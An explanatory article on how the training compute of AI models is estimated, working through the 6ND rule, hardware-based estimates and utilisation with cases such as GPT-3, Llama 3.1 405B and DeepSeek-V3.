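# How much compute it takes to train a frontier AI model, and how the estimates are made

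## What training compute measures and why it is estimated

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, and it is the usual measure of a training run's size. The companies behind the most capable models rarely publish it, so most available figures are outside estimates. Many come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models going back to 1950. Its estimates based on details that a developer published are probably right to within a factor of three. Those based on leaks or a model's test scores could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

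### What happens during training

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. These start at more or less random values, so an untrained model produces gibberish. During training, software splits text into tokens (a token is often a word or part of one) and feeds a sequence of them into the model. The model outputs a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would have improved the prediction, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have helped. It then repeats these steps with more text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

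Almost all the work in this cycle is multiplication and addition, so researchers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one multiplication or addition of two numbers by a computer, as Daniel Filan explains in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), a podcast interview with Epoch AI's director.

Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Everything after it is post-training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4's post-training used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further changes to its parameters. Reinforcement learning is now used more broadly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things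 Anthropic's models learn at that stage. A model's compute total should include both pretraining and post-training, as it does under the definition in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

In a mixture-of-experts model, developers divide parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters. Epoch AI counts only these when it estimates such a model's compute, because the idle experts do no arithmetic for that token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token therefore needs roughly as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

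### From chip-days to FLOP

FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed, like miles and miles per hour. The two are easy to confuse because authors write "FLOPs", "flops" and "FLOPS" for either one, sometimes in the same paper.

A real case shows how to get from one to the other. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it had trained the large version of ImageGPT, an image-generating model, for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip, and a chip-day is one chip running for one day, so this could mean 250 chips for ten days or 2,500 chips for one. At its peak a V100 performs 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI assumed that useful work took up 30% of it. With 86,400 seconds in a day, one chip-day comes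 to

125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 s ≈ 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

and 2,500 of them come to about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

At the same rate, 10²⁵ FLOP, a number that recurs in discussions of leading models, would take about 3.1 million V100-days. That is about 8,500 years on a single chip, or about ten months on ten thousand chips.

Older papers often use another unit, the petaflop/s-day. One petaflop/s-day is the computation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds to 10²⁰.

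Two counting conventions matter when comparing compute figures from different sources. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction, which some measuring tools count as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two, to match how chip makers state peak speeds, so figures can differ by a factor of two even without any uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for precision. It counts a multiplication of two 16-bit numbers the same as one of two 32-bit numbers, although the 32-bit multiplication is more exact and takes longer on most chips.

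### Orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The exponent in 10²⁵ is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10²⁵ is a hundred times 10²³, or two orders of magnitude larger. Small differences in the exponent are easy to overlook, but they represent large differences in compute.

Three models give the scale. The last column converts each figure into time on a single V100 at the rate worked out above.

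| Model | Year | Training compute | Status | Time on one V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer (larger version) | 2017 | about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | estimated | 2 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | reported | 265 years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | estimated | 18,000 years |

The Transformer is the network design behind most of today's language models. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built it for translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and trained the larger version for three and a half days on eight chips. Epoch AI calculated the figure in the table by counting operations layer by layer. Vaswani and colleagues' own estimate was more than three times as high, at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They multiplied the training time by the number of chips and by a speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second for each chip. If Epoch AI's count is right, the chips averaged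 about 30% of that speed. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of peak speed, so most of the gap probably comes from assuming too high a speed.

GPT-3's figure comes from its developer's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which also gives it as 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The researchers calculated the total from the number of parameters and tokens rather than measuring it on the chips. For simplicity, they left out the attention operation, which they estimated is usually less than 10% of the total.

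For GPT-4 there is no developer's figure at all. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the training hardware and the length of the run, and for both it had to rely on second-hand reporting. It grades the record "Speculative", which allows for an error of about thirty times in either direction. (The grade describes the least certain of a model's recorded figures, so the compute estimate may be better than that.)

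By these numbers, GPT-3 took about 45,000 times as much compute as the Transformer, and GPT-4 about 67 times as much as GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT, except GPT-5. The GPT-4 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish a 67-fold increase from a hundredfold one.

Training compute varies too widely to show clearly on a chart with an ordinary linear axis. If GPT-4's bar were a metre tall, GPT-3's would be one and a half centimetres and the Transformer's would be too thin to see. Charts of training compute therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) includes one for Our World in Data, with gridlines that each mark a thousandfold increase. A straight upward line on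 such a chart means that compute grows by a constant factor each year, which is much faster growth than it looks. The logarithmic axis also makes errors look smaller. An estimate that is three times too high appears above its true position by only about a sixth of the distance between gridlines, and one that is thirty times too high by about half. Errors of that size can leave a long-run trend intact, but they may invalidate a comparison between two rival models released in the same month.

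GPT-4's training run is no longer large. It took 90 to 100 days, but *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could have completed 23 runs of that size in a month. The highest estimate for any model a year later, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 45 times the estimate for GPT-4.

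### Why people want the figure

Developers themselves use training compute to forecast what a model will be able to do. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text held back from its training, with the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here C is training compute and L is the loss. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute rises, and c is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. OpenAI fitted the three constants to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after training began, and the prediction was very close. Models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute were enough to predict GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI published the charts with GPT-4's compute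 set to 1, so they show how performance rises with compute but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

People outside the companies want to know how much compute training takes because it helps them judge how AI might progress. AI models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods, and Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue that the future looks very different depending on which has contributed more. More compute requires more advanced chips, which come from a handful of factories, and more electricity, which can require new power plants and grid connections that take years to build. Better methods don't have these limits, so progress that came mainly from them could continue very fast and leave governments little time to react. Ritchie and colleagues compare the problem to the Industrial Revolution, when growth could come from more people working longer hours,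 which has a clear limit, or from machines that let each worker produce more.

Without the compute figure, nobody can tell how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from better methods. If a new model clearly beats last year's but used ten times the compute, scale may explain the whole gain. If it used the same amount, the developer has found a better way to use it. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to state their compute usage routinely.

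Training compute is only an input, and the public should arguably care more about what models can do. Compute tracks capability fairly well across many models, but the link is loose in single cases. For example, Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, though this is currently an outside estimate. Publishing compute figures would still be useful, because a drop from one model to the next is strong evidence that any gain in capability came from methods or from some other use of computing power.

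Anyone who knows how many operations a training run takes and which type of chip it uses can also work out the chip-days, and from those the rental cost and electricity use. Lawmakers also find training compute useful because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. The European Union's AI Act, as Epoch AI notes, uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

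### Why outsiders have to estimate it

OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also omits the model's size and hardware, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. For later models, the company has spread its disclosures across system cards, launch posts and model pages. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes this pattern as a decline in transparency as the products grew more sophisticated.

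Like OpenAI, other leading developers disclose little about training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, went through a timeline of the leading models and found no compute figure from a developer for any of them. Almost all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate. She points out that the companies do have the numbers, because regulators require them.

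Outsiders can estimate undisclosed training compute in three ways. They can count operations, multiplying the model's active parameters by the number of tokens it trained on and the number of operations per parameter per token. They can work from hardware, as in the ImageGPT example, multiplying the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. Or, when a developer has disclosed almost nothing, they can infer the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used.

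## Counting operations from a model's size and its data

For most language models, counting the operations takes one line of arithmetic:

C = 6ND.

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) introduced the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* because they needed a quick measure of compute while studying how a model's loss depends on its size and data.

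### Where the six comes from

Nearly all of a Transformer's parameters are weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a layer multiplies that list by a matrix to produce a new list.

A layer that turns three numbers into two has six weights, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To compute one output, the chip multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. That takes three multiplications and three additions, so both outputs together take six of each. The total is 12 FLOP, or two per weight, and this ratio is the same for a weight matrix of any size. Passing one token forward through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N FLOP.

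The formula 6ND counts each multiplication and its addition as two operations, as chip makers do when they advertise speeds. Someone who counts each pair as one operation gets 3ND, and dividing that by a chip's advertised speed gives half the true training time.

After the forward pass, the training program works backwards from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it starts with an error value for every output and makes two calculations. To find how each weight should change, it multiplies the output's error by the input that the weight acted on and adds the result to a running total for the batch. To find the error values for the previous layer, it multiplies each output's error by each weight and adds up the products. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4N FLOP per token, twice as many as the forward pass. The two passes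 together take 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for the whole run.

Adjusting the weights adds almost no compute, because it happens once per batch instead of once per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its training.

The rule does leave something out. The full expression that Kaplan and colleagues give for the forward pass is

C_forward ≈ 2N + 2 × n_layer × n_ctx × d_model,

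where n_layer is the number of layers, n_ctx is the number of tokens in the context (the stretch of text the model handles at once), and d_model is the width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. The second term is the cost of attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with each other. These comparisons multiply tokens by tokens, with no parameters involved, so 2N doesn't cover them. In a Transformer of standard proportions N is about 12 × n_layer × d_model², which makes the attention term n_ctx / (12 × d_model) of the main one. With a context of 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, that is about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues mostly worked with contexts and widths of this sort, and dropped the term.

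"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves embeddings out of N. An embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and looking up a row takes no arithmetic. Most people who apply the rule now use the total parameter count, which makes little difference for a large model. The input table of Llama 3.1 405B holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total, while the table in Llama 3.1 8B makes up more than 6%.

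### The original Transformer, layer by layer

Instead of using the rule, one can add up the operations in every layer. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, does this for the larger version of the original Transformer. That model translates, so it has an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation, with six layers in each. One encoder layer and one decoder layer together contain three attention sublayers and two feed-forward sublayers. The model represents each token as a list of 1,024 numbers, and Epoch AI assumes an average sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

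A feed-forward sublayer expands the 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and shrinks them again, using two matrices. Its cost per token is

2 × 2 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷ FLOP.

An attention sublayer has 16 heads working in parallel. For every token, each head calculates three lists of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all 20 tokens and uses the results to mix their values. A final matrix turns the output of all the heads back into 1,024 numbers. Epoch AI puts the cost per token at

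2 × 16 × (64 × 192 + 20 × 128 + 64 × 1,024) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁶ FLOP.

The three products in the brackets represent the compute needed to make the query, key and value, to compare and mix them, and to convert the result back. After the last layer, the model scores each of the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

| Part | FLOP per token | How many | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sublayer | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 18 | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
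| Feed-forward sublayer | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 12 | 2.0 × 10⁸ |
| Final scoring layer | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 1 | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| Forward pass | | | 3.1 × 10⁸ |

Training took 300,000 steps with batches of about 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives

3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

This calculation wrongly treats the input to each attention head as 64 numbers wide. Every head in the Transformer works from all 1,024, so the first product in the brackets should be 1,024 × 192. With that correction, an attention sublayer takes 8.5 × 10⁶ FLOP per token, the forward pass takes 4.2 × 10⁸, and the whole run takes about 9.3 × 10¹⁸, a third more than Epoch AI's published figure. The short rule, 6ND, gives a total close to this, 9.6 × 10¹⁸, for the model's 213 million parameters. The corrected total implies that the chips averaged about 40% of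 the speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed, up from 30% under Epoch AI's count. The error is small compared with the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best-documented estimates, but it shows that a longer calculation has more steps where mistakes can occur.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published both the inputs and the answer for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can test the rule on it. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. Each token therefore costs

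6 × 405 × 10⁹ = 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP,

and the whole run costs

2.43 × 10¹² × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is so close to the estimate that Meta almost certainly used the same rule, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how many operations the chips performed.

Meta had used the relationship in the other direction, starting from a compute budget and looking for the best model it could train with it. It trained a range of small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each, found the best size at each level of compute, and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the optimum hardly affect performance at that scale, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

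Chip time offers a better check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the speed of the chips but not the total time they ran. In the main configuration, 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips each averaged 400 trillion FLOP per second, which Meta puts at 41% of their peak. The total time is in Meta's model card, a summary sheet for users. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that carries the card, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B model, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. Multiplying time by speed gives

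30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about 17% more than 6ND.

Lost time could explain much of the gap. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If a tenth of the reported GPU-hours were lost, the hardware figure would fall to 4.0 × 10²⁵. Including attention, which 6ND omits, could raise the 6ND figure to about 4.1 × 10²⁵. The GPU-hours on the model card may also cover post-training.

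However, this check is not fully independent, because engineers usually calculate a chip's useful speed by counting the operations the model needs for a batch and dividing by the time the batch took. A mistake in the number of operations per token would then change both estimates by the same factor, and they would still agree. The agreement is still good evidence that Meta's token count and chip-hours come from the same run.

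### Where the rule goes wrong

#### Long inputs

Nvidia publishes its own layer-by-layer count for Llama 3.1 405B, which its customers use to measure how efficiently their chips run. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, the context length Meta used for most of the training, the count is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is 2.65 × 10¹² per token, 9% above 6N. Nearly all of the excess is attention. (About one percentage point comes from a setting in Nvidia's formula, which has 16 groups of keys and values where Meta's paper lists 8.)

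The number of attention operations per token grows in proportion to context length. The table uses Nvidia's formula to show how much attention adds to 6N for the 405B model and the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

| Context length | Added to 6N, 405B model | Added to 6N, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 8% | 27% |
| 32,768 tokens | 33% | 107% |
| 131,072 tokens | 134% | 430% |

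These are upper limits because Nvidia's formula includes comparisons between every pair of tokens in the sequence, while a language model only needs to compare each token with those before it, which is about half as many. Kaplan and colleagues use an attention term half the size of Nvidia's. Even with Nvidia's term halved, the rule accounts for less than a third of the work for the small model at the longest context.

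Larger models suffer less because they are wider. For models that keep the same proportions as they grow, *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) writes the forward cost as

2N × (1 + σ₁ × n_ctx / N^(1/3) + σ₂ × n_vocab / N^(2/3)),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are constants that depend on the model's shape and n_vocab is the size of the vocabulary. A model with eight times as many parameters has half the relative error from attention and a quarter of the error from the vocabulary. For a large enough model the expression shrinks to 2N.

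Developers also have a reason to keep long inputs rare, since doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the compute needed for attention over all of it. Meta left long inputs to the final stages of pretraining for this reason. It used about 800 billion tokens to raise the context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens in six steps. If it had trained on all of those tokens at the longest setting, attention would have added at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 7% of the reported total. Attention is therefore a minor correction for a frontier model trained mostly on short sequences, but it could be a large one for a small model trained on long documents throughout.

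#### Repeated data

D is the number of tokens that pass through the model, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. An epoch is one complete pass over the data, and Epoch AI's version of the rule multiplies by the number of epochs. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, the dataset held 22.9 billion tokens, but a standard run took 250,000 steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The model therefore processed 131 billion tokens, or almost six epochs. Using the dataset's size as D would make the compute estimate for such a run nearly six times too low.

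An estimator can avoid the problem by multiplying the number of training steps by the batch size, as in the Transformer example. Papers often give both figures in their training details.

#### Images and video

In a text model, nearly every parameter is used once per token. For models that process images, an estimator first has to work out what a token is. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) had to do this at scale in *Hugging Carbon*, which estimates the carbon emissions from training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A Vision Transformer cuts each picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. With 16-pixel patches, a picture 224 pixels on each side becomes 196 tokens, plus one that represents the whole picture. Using the number of pictures as D would therefore make the estimate 197 times too low. For video, the estimator also needs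 to know how many frames the model takes from each clip.

The rule fails for convolutional networks, an older design for images, because they slide a small filter across the picture and reuse the same weights at every position. A filter with 27 weights that stops at every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture does 1.35 million multiply-and-adds, so the parameter count gives almost no indication of how much computation the network does. Wang and colleagues ran each such network on a random input and counted the operations. For diffusion image generators, they added up the operations in each layer.

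Some models combine parts that train differently. When Meta experimented with adding image recognition to Llama 3, it trained an image encoder and connecting layers but kept the language model's parameters fixed. Training doesn't calculate how a fixed parameter should change, so each one requires at most 4 FLOP per token instead of 6.

#### Recomputed activations

The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training software often discards some and recalculates them when the backward pass reaches them. If it recalculates everything, each token goes through a second forward pass, which adds another 2N operations, and the chips do 8ND of work instead of 6ND. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would have been 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third more than Meta reported. Meta says it was able to train on sequences of 8,192 tokens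 without recalculating activations.

Whether to count recomputation depends on the purpose of the estimate. Recomputation uses electricity and chip time but doesn't change the model, so the number of operations performed to train two identical models could differ by a third. The rule gives the smaller number, which is better for comparing models.

#### Total parameters in place of active ones

For a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of active parameters, and it is easy to put in the total by mistake. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) applies 6ND to fifteen recent open models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the compute is

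6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 31 times too high. Trinity Large would then appear to have used slightly more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it used about a thirtieth as much. By DatologyAI's figures, it used less even than Qwen3-8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

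DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, used these figures to argue that better data saves compute. Its own 3-billion-parameter model took 1.8 × 10²² FLOP to train and outperformed LFM-2.5-1.2B, a smaller model that took 1.9 × 10²³. An error of 10% or even 30% in the rule would not eliminate this tenfold difference, but it could easily reverse the order of Trinity Large and Qwen3-8B, whose compute estimates are much closer.

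### How uncertain the six is

Wang and colleagues replace the 6 with a factor c that depends on the balance between attention and the feed-forward layers. They say c typically falls between 5 and 8, and they use 6 as their baseline. For Llama 3.1 405B, that range gives 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 17% below to 33% above the standard figure. In an appendix they widen the range to between 5 and 12, and they use 7 for models with both an encoder and a decoder.

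Long contexts push the true compute per token above 6N, which justifies the upper part of the range. Values below 6 are harder to explain for a dense text model in ordinary training. By the derivation above, each weight in a matrix requires 6 FLOP per token, so c can only be lower if N includes parameters that are used in little or no arithmetic, such as a large embedding table. For a large dense model with a context of a few thousand tokens, c is probably between 6 and 6.6.

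Wang and colleagues multiply the result for mixture-of-experts models by 1.5, because sending tokens to different experts slows the chips down. Their evidence includes a measurement by Meta in which each chip achieved 160 trillion FLOP per second on a dense model but only 115 trillion on a mixture of experts. The adjustment suits an estimate of carbon emissions, because chips still use electricity while they wait, but it would overstate training compute, because they do no arithmetic during that time.

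They also tested which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in their emissions figures, and found that the compute estimate accounts for 66% of it. But that share follows almost directly from the ranges they assumed. They let compute vary by 30%, hardware efficiency by 20% and the carbon intensity of electricity by 10%, and those ranges alone would give compute a share of about 64%.

### Why the method works for open models and fails for closed ones

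When a developer has published N and D, the 6ND rule is usually more accurate than an estimate from hardware. Its error is around 10% for a dense model with ordinary context lengths. An estimator working from hardware who doesn't know what share of peak speed the chips reached has to choose a value from Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50%, and the top of that range gives an estimate 1.7 times as high as the bottom.

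The inputs are also easier to find. Developers disclosed the type of GPU for only 18% of the models that Wang and colleagues examined, and the hours of training for only 3%. Even if the developer of an open model doesn't report its parameter count, anyone can download the model and count, or calculate the total from the number of layers and their widths if the download is impractical. The number of tokens is more often missing, and no one can recover it from the finished model. Wang and colleagues reconstructed it from the training steps and batch size where they could.

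Outsiders usually know neither N nor D for a closed model, and they can't count its parameters if they can reach it only through a website or an app. If guesses for N and D could each be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of nine. A leaked parameter count may not help much unless it comes with the number of active parameters. Even a correct D for pretraining would leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which need their own count. For these reasons, Epoch AI based its estimate of GPT-4's training compute on hardware.

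## Estimating from chips, time and utilisation

An outsider who knows nothing about a model's size or data can still estimate its training compute from the machines that trained it:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that one chip can perform, and utilisation is the share of that peak that goes into useful training operations. The ImageGPT estimate used this method, with OpenAI's figure of 2,500 V100-days giving the number of chips multiplied by the training time.

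### Where the inputs come from

Some developers of open models publish their chip-hours, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. For closed models, estimators use whatever information is available. Epoch AI based its figures for Grok-2 and Grok-3 on the hardware and training time that xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, had described publicly. For other closed models, the chip count comes from a leak or a press report.

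When a company reveals only what a training run cost, dividing that cost by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI used this method for Mistral Large, with prices from the cloud company Scaleway. The method needs a fairly precise cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If the cost was $40 million and the price was $4 an hour, the run used 10 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation. If the cost was $80 million and the price was $2 an hour, with 50% utilisation and the doubled speed that H100s reach on 8-bit numbers, the estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as high.

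Data centres are also hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings and their cooling equipment, and permits may list the power supply or the number of backup generators. From the power supply, an analyst can estimate roughly how many chips a site could run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern data centre, for a total of about 1,380 watts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts could therefore run about 73,000 H100s. The number would be different for other chips, so the analyst also has to know which chips the owner installed.

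Satellite images helped in estimating the compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch AI used images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another analyst's estimate to put the cluster at between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It estimated that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. With a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip and utilisation of 30% to 50%, the lowest values together give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the highest give 7 × 10²⁶. The inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, a more reasonable range is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which relied on benchmark scores for GPT-4.5, gives a lower figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵.

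### Number formats

Peak speed looks like the easiest input, because chip makers publish it. But every chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format.

A format sets how many bits the chip uses to store a number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. Some of the bits hold an exponent, which determines how large or small the number can be, and others hold its digits. BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers nearly the same range, but it keeps fewer digits than FP16. Chips process shorter numbers faster because they take less time to move out of memory and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. According to *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified*, an H100 reaches about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and about 2,000 trillion in FP8.

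When a paper doesn't name the number format, the estimator has to guess. Epoch AI notes that models from before 2019 typically used FP32. It illustrates the uncertainty with MedBERT, which trained for a week on a single V100. The chip and the time are both known, but the developers didn't report the format or whether they used the V100's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices. Those two omissions alone leave the compute uncertain by a factor of four.

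Epoch AI doesn't adjust its totals for number format, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in FP8 could in theory take half the chip-hours of a BF16 run with the same total. Converting a total into cost or electricity therefore requires knowing the format.

### Utilisation

Besides slow data transfer, waiting also keeps chips below their peak. In a large run, different chips hold different layers of the model, so some sit idle until the earlier layers have finished. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured this in the company's own training. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, they report that chips spent about two seconds of each 19.9-second training step waiting in this way.

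Hardware failures also waste time, which a utilisation figure based on the time for a single batch leaves out. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, reports goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on useful new training steps. Google raised goodput from 85% to 97% for its largest job. Chips that reach 40% of peak while training runs smoothly would average 34% over the whole job at the lower goodput and 39% at the higher. If the seconds in the hardware formula include time lost to failures, the utilisation figure should be the whole-job average.

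### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for anyone to estimate the compute both ways. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and a pretraining run of 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. (The better-known total of 2.788 million hours, from which DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.6 million, includes later work to lengthen the context and post-training.) The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. It has slower connections between chips but the same peak speed in these formats. Dividing the compute by the chip-time gives the average speed of each chip:

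3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 s) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

That is 35% of the H800's peak in BF16 and 17% of its peak in FP8, the format DeepSeek used for most of the heavy arithmetic.

Other analysts have published different percentages for the same run. Epoch AI calculated 23% because it assumed that DeepSeek had the slower of two H800 versions, with an FP8 peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Zhao and colleagues later described the cluster as having the faster version, so 17% is probably right. *DeepSeek V3 & R1 Demystified* gives 20% because it lowers the peak to exclude the 20 of each chip's 132 processing units that DeepSeek reserved for communication. All three percentages describe chips running at the same speed but compare it with different peaks, so a utilisation figure means little unless the peak is also given.

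FP8 should in theory have doubled the speed of the main matrix multiplications. DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive parts in BF16 or FP32, which are slower. The 8-bit multiplications also needed extra work, because H800s keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products. DeepSeek therefore regularly moved the partial sums to circuits that could add them more exactly. In trials on two smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with BF16.

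Communication was probably a larger obstacle. In each of 58 layers, the model sends every token to eight experts, most of them on other chips. Each token is sent as 7,168 two-byte numbers, and Epoch AI calculated that 14.8 trillion tokens would create about 10²⁰ bytes of traffic. At 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, sending the tokens to the experts in the forward pass would take 11 days. With the return trip and the backward pass, communication alone could have taken longer than the entire run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating, and it limited each token to experts on at most four servers.

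Zhao and colleagues report a higher speed than the one derived above, 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 39% of the BF16 peak. They counted 250 billion FLOP per token, while 6 × 37 billion gives 222 billion, because they included attention. They also report a speed that counts attention between all pairs of tokens, as Nvidia's formula does, which adds another 30 billion FLOP per token. That addition covers the half of the pairs that a language model doesn't need, so the half it does need must take about the same, which is close to the gap of 28 billion. With attention included, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

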